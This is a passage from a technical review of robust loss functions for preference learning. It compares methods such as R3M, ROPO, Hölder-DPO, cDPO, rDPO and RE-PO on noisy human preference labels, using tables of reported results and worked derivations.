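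| R3M with DPO | 64.1% | 63.5% ± 3.2 | 62.1% | 62.3% ± 0.2 |
| SLiC | 62.3% | 62.6% ± 1.5 | 58.4% | 59.5% ± 0.5 |
| IPO | 54.5% | 53.6% ± 2.0 | 55.1% | 51.9% ± 1.6 |
| Filtering | 55.1% | 53.3% ± 0.7 | 62.6% | 63.2% ± 0.7 |

R3M beat DPO on both tasks in both versions. Filtering did slightly better than R3M on summaries but much worse on dialogue. SLiC, which uses the hinge loss, came close to R3M on dialogue.

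With 800 prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, and the difference between two such independent rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The preprint's gains of 4.3 points on dialogue and 4.4 on summaries are each about 1.8 standard errors. These standard errors ignore variation between training runs, which is large for dialogue. In the NeurIPS version, the intervals for DPO and R3M overlap on dialogue but not on summaries, where the gain is only 2.3 points. It is unclear how many runs were used to compute those intervals, because the table describes them as covering three seeds, but the researchers write in the checklist at the end of the paper that they used only one seed for the language tasks.

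The dialogue gain is also surprisingly large for such a small change to the loss. R3M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels. The team tried λ values of 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85, so the cap lowered a flagged label's pull by at most 0.25. If 1.2% is typical of the whole run, the average reduction over all labels was at most 0.003, compared with a pull of 0.5 per label when DPO training starts. Most of the gain more likely came from variation between runs or from the extra tuning. A real effect is more plausible on summaries, where R3M flagged 10.8% of labels and the lowest λ tried was 0.65, so the average reduction could have been as large as 0.038.

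Bukharin and colleagues take the two percentages as a sign that both datasets contain wrong labels and that the summaries may contain more. Claude 3 did agree with the recorded label less often when R3M had flagged it. But the share of flagged labels depends on λ, which the team tuned separately for each task, and on how far the margins have spread at the time of counting. The 1.2% is also far below other estimates of wrong labels in HH-RLHF. It is better read as the share of labels to which this particular model gave a very low probability.

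The team also flipped 10% or 20% of the training labels at random and compared methods by a winning score, which is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses. R3M scored higher than DPO at both flip rates on both tasks, and its lead on summaries was larger with flipped labels than without. But on dialogue, all the scores for both methods lie within about 0.06 of one another, and each has a standard error of about 0.025.

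Neighbouring values of λ also beat the plain loss, so the results didn't depend on one exact value. For language models, though, the team tried only values from 0.65 to 0.85, which keep the loss close to the logistic loss. The experiments therefore don't show how a strong cap would affect a language model.

### Later tests

The closest later test of R3M's penalty is a simulation by Luo and colleagues, who propose a competing method, RW-DPO. RW-DPO gives each label a weight between 0 and 1 and treats a label with weight 0 as reversed. The simulated reward is a weighted sum of features, so they could measure how far each method's estimated feature weights were from the true ones. They tuned every method on clean validation data and repeated each setting 100 times.

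The first two results columns are averages over tests in which 10 to 40% of labels were flipped at random. Relative error is the distance between the estimated and true weights, divided by the length of the true weights. The angle between them, in radians, does not depend on their lengths. The other columns come from a separate test in which 5 or 10% of labels were flipped, all on pairs with a true reward difference of at least 3.5.

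| Method | Relative error | Angle | Flips flagged | Clean labels flagged | Flags that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 0.632 | 0.383 | – | – | – |
| Corrections with R3M's penalty | 0.393 | 0.377 | 99% | 35% | 19% |
| Dropping suspect labels | 0.410 | 0.383 | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |

R3M's penalty cut the relative error by more than a third but hardly changed the angle. It therefore mostly restored the size of the rewards, which random flips shrink, and barely improved the rankings, which depend only on the direction of the weights. The penalty helped more with flips on clear pairs, where it reduced the angle from 0.150 to 0.121. RW-DPO lowered it further, to 0.092, and dropping suspect labels lowered it to 0.095.

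R3M's penalty was a poor detector of flipped labels. It found nearly all of them but also flagged about a third of the clean labels, so four in five flags were false alarms. The tuning selected for accurate weights, which probably favoured a low λ. A low λ flags many clean labels, as it does with the Huber loss on graded comparisons.

Any method has trouble identifying flips when the two responses have similar rewards. Luo and colleagues consider a single label that is equally likely to be flipped or not, and suppose the true reward difference d is known. Even then, the best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3. Finding every flip among n labels requires differences of roughly log n. For the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF this is about 12, a difference at which only about one rater in 160,000 would prefer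 the lower-reward response.

Recent comparisons of robust methods for language models tend to omit R3M. Luo and colleagues include its penalty in their simulations but not in their language-model runs. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, use the same base model, two tasks and winning score as Bukharin and colleagues, but compare their method with other variants of DPO rather than with R3M. *PLC-DPO* reports results for six robust methods, not including R3M, over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also leaves R3M out of its robust baselines. These comparisons therefore neither confirm nor contradict R3M's gains on dialogue and summaries.

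## Losses that ignore labels the model finds very unlikely

With the clipped logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the margin is the same for any label that contradicts the model's prediction, however low a probability the model gives that label. A redescending loss instead flattens out as the margin becomes very negative, so its gradient falls to zero.

The idea comes from robust statistics. Tukey's biweight, which Menon and colleagues mention as an early example, applies it to graded ratings. A rating with residual u pulls on the estimate with strength u(1 − u²/c²)² if u is within c of zero, and has no pull otherwise. With c = 3, the ratings −3, 1, 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, the mean of the last four, whereas the Huber loss gave 1.25. But a fit that starts at −3 stays there, because the other four ratings are more than 3 away and have no pull. Redescending losses for A-or-B labels also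 ignore outliers, and they can also leave a fit stuck at a bad starting point.

### A fixed chance of random answers

The simplest redescending loss for comparisons is also one of the oldest in deep reward modelling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained reward models for simulated robots and Atari games on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some errors even when one clip is far better, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model such errors are vanishingly rare.

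A random answer favours each clip half the time, so a label with margin m has probability

0.9σ(m) + 0.05,

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this. No label's probability can fall below 5%, so the loss never exceeds 3.0. The size of its slope is

0.9σ(m)σ(−m)/(0.9σ(m) + 0.05).

The pull is 0.45 at a margin of 0, peaks at 0.63 near −1.5, and then falls. At a margin of −5 it is 0.11, compared with 0.99 for the plain logistic loss. A random answer can explain a very unlikely label, so the rewards don't have to fit that label.

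If the assumed rate of random answers is right, this loss recovers the clean rewards. Suppose 90% of attentive raters prefer A. With 10% random answers, A gets 86% of the labels, and solving 0.9σ(d) + 0.05 = 0.86 gives σ(d) = 0.9. If there is more noise than assumed, the correction is too small. For example, if 30% of labels are flipped, which is equivalent to 60% random answers, A gets 66% of the labels. The fitted difference is then 0.74, only slightly closer to the clean value of 2.20 than the plain logistic loss's 0.66.

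### Absolute error on the predicted probability

Another loss, which doesn't require assuming a noise rate, is the absolute error of the model's prediction. The model gives the label probability σ(m), so this error is 1 − σ(m) = σ(−m). Machine-learning papers call it the sigmoid loss. Its slope has size σ(m)σ(−m), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.0066 at −5.

Uniform flips don't change which model minimises this loss:

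1. If a label with loss σ(−m) is flipped, its loss becomes σ(m), which is 1 − σ(−m).
2. With flips at rate e, the expected loss is (1 − e)σ(−m) + e(1 − σ(−m)), or (1 − 2e)σ(−m) + e.
3. Averaged over all pairs, the noisy loss is therefore (1 − 2e) times the clean loss, plus e.

The same rewards minimise both for any e below one half. The argument doesn't depend on the data or the model, so it also covers linear rewards. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the general version for classification with any number of classes and any symmetric loss, meaning one whose values over all possible labels add up to a constant.

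Flips also multiply the average gradient by 1 − 2e. With unlimited labels and small steps, training with 30% flips therefore follows the same path as training on clean labels, at 40% of the speed. Starting from zero weights, this training learns to correctly rank all four pairs on which the logistic loss and its clipped version fail.

The loss discards information about how strong a preference is. If a share p of raters prefers A, the expected loss at a reward difference d is p − (2p − 1)σ(d). For any p above one half, this keeps falling as d grows, so the optimum is an infinite margin in favour of A, whether 51% or 99% of raters preferred it.

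In practice training stops earlier, and the margins keep some information about how the votes split because close votes pull more weakly. Suppose each pair's reward difference starts at zero and moves freely at a speed equal to its average pull. When a pair with 99% of votes on one side reaches 4.5, a 60% pair has reached 2.7 and a 51% pair 0.5. The margins therefore depend on how long training lasted as well as on the votes.

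The guarantee is weaker when flip rates differ between pairs. Ghosh and colleagues show that if every pair has a flip rate below one half, the model fitted to noisy labels has a clean loss of at most ρ/(1 − 2e). Here ρ is the lowest achievable clean loss and e is now the highest flip rate. If raters honestly split 80 to 20 on every pair, ρ is 0.2. A highest flip rate of 30% then gives a bound of 0.5, the loss of a model that is undecided on every pair. With unequal rates, the guarantee is exact only if ρ = 0, meaning that honest raters never disagree.

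### Tests of symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues apply symmetric losses to preference data in a variant of DPO they call SymPO. They test the sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses. The ramp loss is a straight-line version of the sigmoid loss that is flat for margins below −1 or above 1. The unhinged loss, 1 − m, is symmetric but not redescending, because its slope has size 1 at every margin.

The first test uses reward models trained on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where larger digits have higher rewards and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how often the models gave the higher reward to the larger digit in unseen pairs, averaged over five runs.

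| Labels flipped | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

With 30% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss beat the logistic loss by almost 15 points. The theory for unlimited data doesn't explain this gap, because it predicts that the logistic loss would also order each pair correctly. It also predicts that flips won't harm any of the three symmetric losses, yet all three lost at least 16 points by the time 40% of labels were flipped. The network trained for 100 passes over the data, long enough to memorise many wrong labels. Losses whose gradient shrinks towards zero on labels the model finds very unlikely probably reduce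 this memorisation. The unhinged loss, whose gradient doesn't shrink, did much worse than the other two symmetric losses.

The gains on language models were smaller. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B with each loss for one pass over 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often the model's answer was more helpful than a reference answer.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 20% | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
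|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 85.1% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss beat DPO by 1.3 to 3.0 points without added label flips and by 2.5 to 5.2 points with them. The ten random seeds for each figure varied only the generated answers, so the figures don't reflect differences between training runs. DPO lost only about five points when 40% of the labels were flipped, which left little for a robust loss to recover. A model has much less opportunity to memorise wrong labels in one pass over the data than in 100.

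### ROPO's mixture of two losses

ROPO's loss, in the second row of that table, mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, define it as

C × (−log σ(m) + ασ(−m)), where C = 4α/(1 + α)².

The constant C keeps the largest possible pull at 1. In their main experiments, α is 14, so the sigmoid part has 14 times the weight of the logistic part. They keep some of the logistic loss because the sigmoid loss alone turns every preference into a majority vote, which they worry could make a model discriminate against minorities.

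The logistic part also prevents the mixture from fully redescending. As the margin becomes very negative, the sigmoid part's pull vanishes but the logistic part's pull approaches C. At α = 14, C is about 0.25, so a very unlikely label keeps about a quarter of the maximum pull. Liang and colleagues also tried α = 6 and α = 30, which leave about one half and one eighth. The smaller α did better on dialogue and the larger α on summaries, which they attribute to summary quality being more objective.

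The full ROPO method also drops the 20% of labels with the highest loss and generates new responses to replace some of the removed data. An experiment with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback added these parts one at a time. The figures are win rates against an older OpenAI model, judged by GPT-4.

| Method | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
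| With filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With filtering and new responses | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

The loss alone lowered the score by 1.4 points without added flips and raised it by 3.7 points at 40% flips. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of their method, but in this experiment changing the loss contributed more at both noise levels. On summaries of Reddit posts, the full method reached 75.8% at 40% flips, compared with 49.6% for DPO. Liang and colleagues didn't test the parts separately on this task, so it's unclear how much of that 26-point gap came from the loss.

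### The partly clipped loss

Menon and colleagues proposed another compromise between the logistic and absolute losses, which also did well in their synthetic tests. The clipped logistic loss caps the slope with respect to the margin. The partly clipped loss caps the slope with respect to the label's predicted probability u = σ(m). For the logistic loss, −log u, that slope has size 1/u, which grows without limit as u approaches zero. With a cap of τ, the loss is

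- −log u if u is above 1/τ
- 1 + log τ − τu if u is 1/τ or less.

In the second case, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin m has magnitude τσ(m)σ(−m), which approaches zero as the model assigns the label a lower probability. The loss equals the absolute error at τ = 1 and approaches the logistic loss as τ grows.

A moderate τ keeps more information about close votes than absolute error does. The next table shows the fitted reward difference for one pair with unlimited labels.

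| Raters who prefer A | Logistic | 10% random answers | Partly clipped, τ = 10 | Partly clipped, τ = 2 | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | ∞ |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1.10 | ∞ |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.10 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 | 2.20 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 99% | 4.60 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

Under the partly clipped loss, the margin becomes infinite once A's share reaches τ/(1 + τ), which is two thirds for τ = 2 and 91% for τ = 10.

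Flipped labels can still change the optimum, but only by a limited amount. Menon and colleagues compare the loss of a label with the loss of its flipped version. If the two always added up to the same number, as they do for absolute error, flips would do no harm. For τ = 2, the sum varies only between 1.39 and 1.69. They conclude that the best model on clean labels is also close to the best on noisy labels.

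Rearranging their argument gives a more useful bound. When labels are flipped at rate e, the model fitted to them has a clean loss within eR/(1 − 2e) of the lowest possible, where R is the range of the sum. With 30% of labels flipped, the bound is 0.23 for τ = 2, which is informative because a model that is undecided on every pair has a loss of 0.69. For τ = 10 the bound is 1.44, too loose to rule out a useless model. The logistic loss has no such bound because its sum has no upper limit.

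The image experiments by Menon and colleagues show why one might accept a weaker guarantee. The table gives test accuracy after training on partly corrupted labels, with τ = 2 for CIFAR-10 and τ = 10 for CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Labels corrupted | Logistic | Absolute error | Partly clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 92.4% | 91.3% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 61.4% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 40.6% | 69.3% | 72.2% |
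| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 66.6% | 12.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 29.9% | 5.7% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 11.4% | 3.6% | 18.5% |

On CIFAR-100, absolute error failed even with clean labels. With a hundred classes, an untrained network gives the correct label a probability of about 1%. At that probability, the gradient with respect to the correct label's logit is only about 0.01, so the loss nearly ignores every correct label at the start of training. This failure is much less likely in reward modelling, because comparisons have two possible labels and training starts at a probability of one half, where the gradient of absolute error is largest.

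A fixed τ can also suit one stage of training but not another. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the cap at every step, using an estimate of how much wrong and correct labels contribute to the gradient. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy only from 84.6% to 85.2% when half the labels were replaced uniformly, but from 44.2% to 78.3% when the chance of error depended on the image. Tests with uniform flips may therefore overstate how safe a fixed cap is on human labels, whose error rates vary from pair to pair.

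### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues derive a redescending loss from the density power divergence, a measure from robust statistics of how far apart two distributions are. They call it Hölder-DPO, after the wider family of divergences to which this one belongs. With u = σ(m), the loss for one label is

−(1 + γ)u^γ + γu^(1+γ),

and its pull on the margin is γ(1 + γ)u^γ(1 − u)². The factor u^γ makes the pull vanish for unlikely labels, and a larger γ makes it vanish faster. The default is γ = 2.

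The paper doesn't derive what this loss converges to on a single pair, but balancing the pulls shows that it depends on γ:

- At γ = 1 the loss is (1 − u)² − 1, the squared error of the predicted probability minus a constant. The optimum is the vote share, so flips shrink the margins just as they do under the logistic loss.
- For any γ below 2, the fitted difference is log(p/(1 − p))/(2 − γ), so it grows as γ approaches 2.
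- At γ = 2 the losses of a label and its flipped version always add up to −1. The default loss is therefore symmetric, like absolute error. Uniform flips don't change its optimum, which is a majority vote.
- Above 2 the result also depends on the starting point. With γ = 4 and a 60% vote for A, a difference that starts above −0.20 grows without limit, but one that starts below −0.20 falls without limit and ranks B first.

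This dependence on γ comes from an approximation. The divergence contains a sum over all possible labels, which Fujisawa and colleagues replace with an average over the recorded ones. They list this as a limitation. If the sum included both possible labels of each pair, the optimum would be the noisy vote share for every γ. The approximation therefore makes the default loss immune to uniform flips when the model can fit any reward difference.

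### Whether earlier methods redescend

Fujisawa and colleagues write that no earlier alignment method has the redescending property. Their theorem covers five losses: DPO, IPO and three variants of DPO designed for noisy labels (cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO). As the model becomes more certain that a flipped label is wrong, the label's influence on the fitted model grows without limit under IPO and approaches a constant above zero under the other four.

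The theorem is correct for those five losses, but it doesn't support the broader claim. In the paper's formula, a flipped label's influence is proportional to the gradient of its loss, so any loss whose slope vanishes at very negative margins will redescend, provided the optimum meets the theorem's other conditions. The next table compares slopes. Its last column shows how long one label's margin would take to rise from −5 to 0 if it moved at a speed equal to the label's pull.

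| Loss | Pull at 0 | Pull at −1 | Pull at −3 | Pull at −5 | Time from −5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 6 |
| Clipped logistic, λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 11 |
| 10% random answers | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 15 |
| Partly clipped, τ = 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.013 | 79 |
| Absolute error | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.045 | 0.0066 | 158 |
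| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.012 | 0.0003 | 1,940 |

The last four losses redescend. Christiano and colleagues used one of them for reward models in 2017, eight years before Hölder-DPO. Absolute error also redescends, and it appeared in preference training in 2024 as the main part of ROPO's loss, though the full mixture does not redescend. *FocalPO* (2025), another DPO variant that predates Hölder-DPO, gives the most weight to pairs with margins near zero and little to those the model strongly contradicts. Hölder-DPO therefore adds a new member to an existing family, along with a method for estimating the noise rate.

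### Results with Hölder-DPO

The largest models in the experiments were Ministral-8B and NeMo-12B. They were trained on OASST1, a set of multilingual conversations, with 40% of the preference labels flipped. The figures are win rates judged by GPT-4.

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

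Hölder-DPO beat DPO by 5.1 and 4.5 points, and the next best method by about 2.7. The paper gives no error bars for this test. It also doesn't compare Hölder-DPO with the sigmoid loss or ROPO, so we can't tell whether the new loss improves on these simpler ones, which have similar slopes.

In another test, Fujisawa and colleagues varied γ. They trained GPT2-large to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, and scored the reviews with a sentiment classifier. They then estimated the share of flipped labels and flagged that share of the labels, starting with the least likely. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

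| γ | Average reward | Estimated share flipped | Flagged labels that were flips | Flips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

Fujisawa and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a higher γ gives a better estimate of the noise but less precise flags. From γ = 2 to γ = 6, the method finds many more of the flips, but its precision falls, mainly because it flags many more labels overall. The low reward at γ = 1 fits the calculation above, since γ = 1 is the only setting in the table where flips shrink the fitted margins.

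The test was also easier than finding flips in real data. It included only pairs whose true rewards differed by more than 0.1, which removed the near ties where flips are hardest to identify. In another test, on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, the method identified flips almost perfectly, but GPT-4 had written the preferred answers in that dataset, so a model could detect the flips by recognising GPT-4's style.

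### The estimate of 25% noise

The estimated share of bad labels, after some rearrangement, is

1 − mean(u) × mean(u^γ)/mean(u^(1+γ)),

where u is the probability that the trained model gives to each recorded label. If the model gives a probability of 1 to every correct label and 0 to every wrong one, the formula returns the exact share of wrong labels. If the model is undecided on every label, it returns zero. The estimate therefore depends on how far training has pushed the margins apart. In the film-review test it was accurate up to 20% flips and too low beyond that at the default γ.

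On HH-RLHF without artificial flips, using the 2.8-billion-parameter model Phi-2, the estimated noise rate was about 25%. This estimate can't separate errors from disagreement. If raters made no mistakes but split 75 to 25 on every pair, the best-fitting model at γ = 2 would give the majority's labels a probability of 1 and the minority's labels 0, and the formula would still give a noise rate of 25%. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their framework treats minority opinions as noise and advise against using it where those opinions matter.

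The method also assumes that the true model gives flipped labels almost no probability, which is false for close pairs. If 60% of raters prefer A, a label for B has a true probability of 40%.

In many of the flagged examples that the researchers read, the prompt asked for something harmful and both responses supplied it. The label on such a pair may be arbitrary, but it isn't clearly reversed. Removing the flagged labels still improved every method they tested. Plain DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data, so on this dataset the loss was more useful for finding suspect labels than for training the final model.

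### Bad starting points and hard labels

A redescending loss isn't convex, so gradient descent can settle on a poor solution even when a much better one exists. This can happen in the earlier example, where nine correctly labelled pairs differ by 1 in a feature and one wrongly labelled pair differs by 10.

Under absolute error, the best solution is a large positive weight w on the feature, which puts the nine correctly labelled pairs in the right order but does not fit the wrong label. The total loss approaches 1 as w grows. But at w = 0, the loss has the same slope with respect to the margin for all ten labels. The nine correct labels pull w up with a combined strength of 2.25, and the wrong one pulls it down with a strength of 2.5. Training from w = 0 therefore ends at w = −0.07, with a loss of 4.99 and all nine correctly labelled pairs in the wrong order. Training from w = 0.1 reaches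 the good solution. The logistic loss gives w = −0.02 from any starting point.

DPO also starts with every margin at zero. As under the logistic loss, whether the model first learns to agree with the correct labels rather than the wrong ones depends on how many correct labels there are and on the features behind them. A redescending loss then tends to preserve what the model learned first. This makes it risky to continue training a reward model on new labels that correct its mistakes, because those are the labels to which it assigns the lowest probability. If the old model puts a margin of −5 on a correct label, absolute error gives that label 1/150 of the gradient it would have under the logistic loss.

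The same applies to labels that are correct but hard. A rater may notice a subtle error in a fluent answer that the model has learned to favour. The loss treats the resulting label the same as a careless one. If 15% of labels were bad, the rates that Song and colleagues measured on HH-RLHF would imply that about three quarters of the labels with negative margins were correct.

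## Robust losses compared with label correction and filtering

A redescending loss weights a label only by its margin. Other methods use more information, such as an estimated flip rate, each rater's record, or the predictions of a second reward model. Several still amount to losses of the kind already described.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Suppose uniform flips affect a known share e of the labels, and write L(m) for the logistic loss, −log σ(m). Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, softens each label. It counts a label as 1 − e of a vote for the recorded winner and e of a vote for the loser:

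(1 − e)L(m) + eL(−m).

On average, softening has the same effect as flipping a further share e of the labels, so it doesn't undo the original flips. If 90% of raters prefer A and flips reduce A's share to 66%, softening at 30% reduces it again, to 56%. The fitted difference falls from 0.66 to 0.26, even further from the clean value of 2.20. cDPO helps by stopping margins from growing indefinitely. At e = 0.3, a label starts to pull its own margin down once that margin exceeds 0.85, which limits how firmly the model can memorise a wrong label.

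Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it. Their loss, rDPO, is

[(1 − e)L(m) − eL(−m)]/(1 − 2e).

The rDPO loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the clean loss. Take a flip rate of e = 0.3 and a clean label with a margin of 1, whose logistic loss is 0.31. The rDPO loss is −0.44 if the label is kept and 2.06 if it is flipped, which changes the margin to −1. The average is 0.7 × (−0.44) + 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.31.

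Because L(−m) = L(m) + m, the formula simplifies to L(m) − em/(1 − 2e). The correction adds a constant to every label's pull on the margin, 0.75 at e = 0.3 and 2 at e = 0.4. With unlimited labels and the correct value of e, rDPO correctly ranks all four pairs on which the logistic loss and its clipped version fail. Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't cover rDPO, because its loss keeps falling below zero as the margin grows. This is a weakness when there are few labels per pair, because every label, including the wrong ones, keeps pushing its margin up without limit.

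One can also maximise the probability of the noisy label itself, which gives the loss

−log[(1 − e)σ(m) + eσ(−m)].

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues set this loss aside as biased because its average over label flips differs from the clean loss. On a single pair, however, it has the same optimum as rDPO. If A gets a share q of the noisy labels, both losses are minimised where σ(d) = (q − e)/(1 − 2e). For the 66% pair this is 0.36/0.4 = 0.9, which recovers the clean vote.

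The next table compares the losses. It uses e = 0.3 for the pulls and gives the fitted differences for the 90% pair with 30% of its labels flipped.

| Loss | Pull at −3 | Pull at 0 | Pull at 3 | Fitted difference, e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| cDPO | 0.65 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| rDPO | 1.70 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 2.20 | ∞ |
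| Noisy-label likelihood | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1.19 | 2.20 | ∞ |

The last three columns show why a correction needs the right rate. Assuming too low a rate leaves some of the shrinkage, and assuming too high a rate can make the margin infinite. The order of the two responses is right in every case, so with unlimited labels a wrong rate affects only the size of the rewards.

A developer can't infer the flip rate from the labels of one pair. If 66% of the labels favor one response, the true share could be 66% with no flips or 90% with 30% of labels flipped. A developer can train models with several assumed rates and keep the rate whose model best predicts held-out labels. Uniform flips in the held-out labels lower every model's accuracy but don't change which model is more accurate. On HH-RLHF, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best results at 0.1.

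They also ran a film-review test like Fujisawa and colleagues', again with 40% of labels flipped. On these noisy labels, the average sentiment score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. The rDPO score was as high as that of DPO trained on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.94 with the correction, 0.87 with softened labels and 0.78 with the plain loss. These are all tests of the final policy, on noise that matches the formula's assumption.

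### A 2026 loss with a 2017 ancestor

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a loss called URM for reward models and UDPO for DPO:

−log[(e^m + a)/(e^m + 1)], where a = e/(1 − e).

In this formula, e^m is the exponential of the margin, while the e in a is the flip rate. Dividing through shows that the loss equals the noisy-label likelihood plus a constant. At a flip rate of 5%, it is the loss Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, since 0.95σ(m) + 0.05σ(−m) = 0.9σ(m) + 0.05. This correction method is therefore also a redescending loss, with the flip rate as a tunable setting.

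Wang and colleagues prove that setting the assumed error rate too high does no harm, but their proof assumes that all raters would agree if nobody made mistakes, in which case the correct margin is infinite. When honest raters split 90 to 10, the correct margin is 2.20, but the table shows an infinite one. They also write that rDPO does not tolerate too high a rate. That may be true in practice, but on a single pair with unlimited labels, their loss and rDPO have the same optimum at every assumed rate.

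### Estimating how reliable each label is

A single flip rate treats all raters and all pairs alike. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability η for each rater, meaning the probability that the rater's label is correct. Training repeats four steps:

1. Compute p, the probability that the current model gives to the recorded label.
2. Estimate the probability that the label is correct, w = pη/(pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
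3. Train on the recorded label with weight w and on the reversed label with weight 1 − w.
4. Move the rater's η towards the average w of that rater's labels.

A label with a margin of −3 has a probability of 5% under the model. If its rater has η = 0.9, w is 0.31 and the label still pulls its margin up with a strength of 0.26. If the rater has η = 0.6, w is 0.07 and the pull is only 0.02. For a fixed η, the pull equals that of the noisy-label likelihood with e = 1 − η. RE-PO adds a separate rate for each rater and a way to learn it.

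Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model already predicts clean preferences perfectly, in which case the method would be unnecessary. But in a small experiment with artificial noise, the estimates stayed close to the true values even though the model was imperfect.

On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters, RE-PO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 31.8% with a Mistral model, compared with 28.8% for DPO, and 41.1% with a Llama model, compared with 36.7%. Most of the other tests used data without rater identities, so the method estimated one reliability for the whole dataset. In those tests, the largest gain was 7.0 points, with Mistral. Changing either the starting reliability or the speed of the updates reduced that gain to between 1.6 and 4.9 points, and the chosen settings were the ones that scored best on the benchmark the paper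 reports.

*When Human Preferences Flip* lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair. Its method, FA-DPO, uses a logistic regression to predict each pair's flip rate from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their text is, and their implied rewards. It then uses that rate in the noisy-label likelihood. If the predicted rate exceeds one half, the language model trains on the reversed label. Training alternates between updating the regression and the language model.

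Qu and colleagues learn a weight for each label without assuming a particular pattern of flips. They show that the weights undo the noise if the ratio of the weights on opposing labels equals the clean odds divided by the noisy odds. In the 90% example, a label for A should count 9/1.94 = 4.6 times as much as a label for B. A small network, trained with a second objective, computes the weights from the implied rewards of the two responses.

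Their proof requires clean labels for this second objective. The method uses no clean labels and rewards the model for making the same prediction after a prompt is translated into Chinese and back. A model can make the same wrong prediction both times, so the proof doesn't cover the method. In their experiments with randomly flipped labels, the method outperformed several DPO variants, mostly at medium and high noise.

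### Filtering with a second reward model

Filtering removes suspect labels. If the model's own predictions decide which labels to drop, filtering resembles a redescending loss with a sharp cutoff and has the same weakness. Once the model has learned a mistake, it will discard the labels that could correct that mistake.

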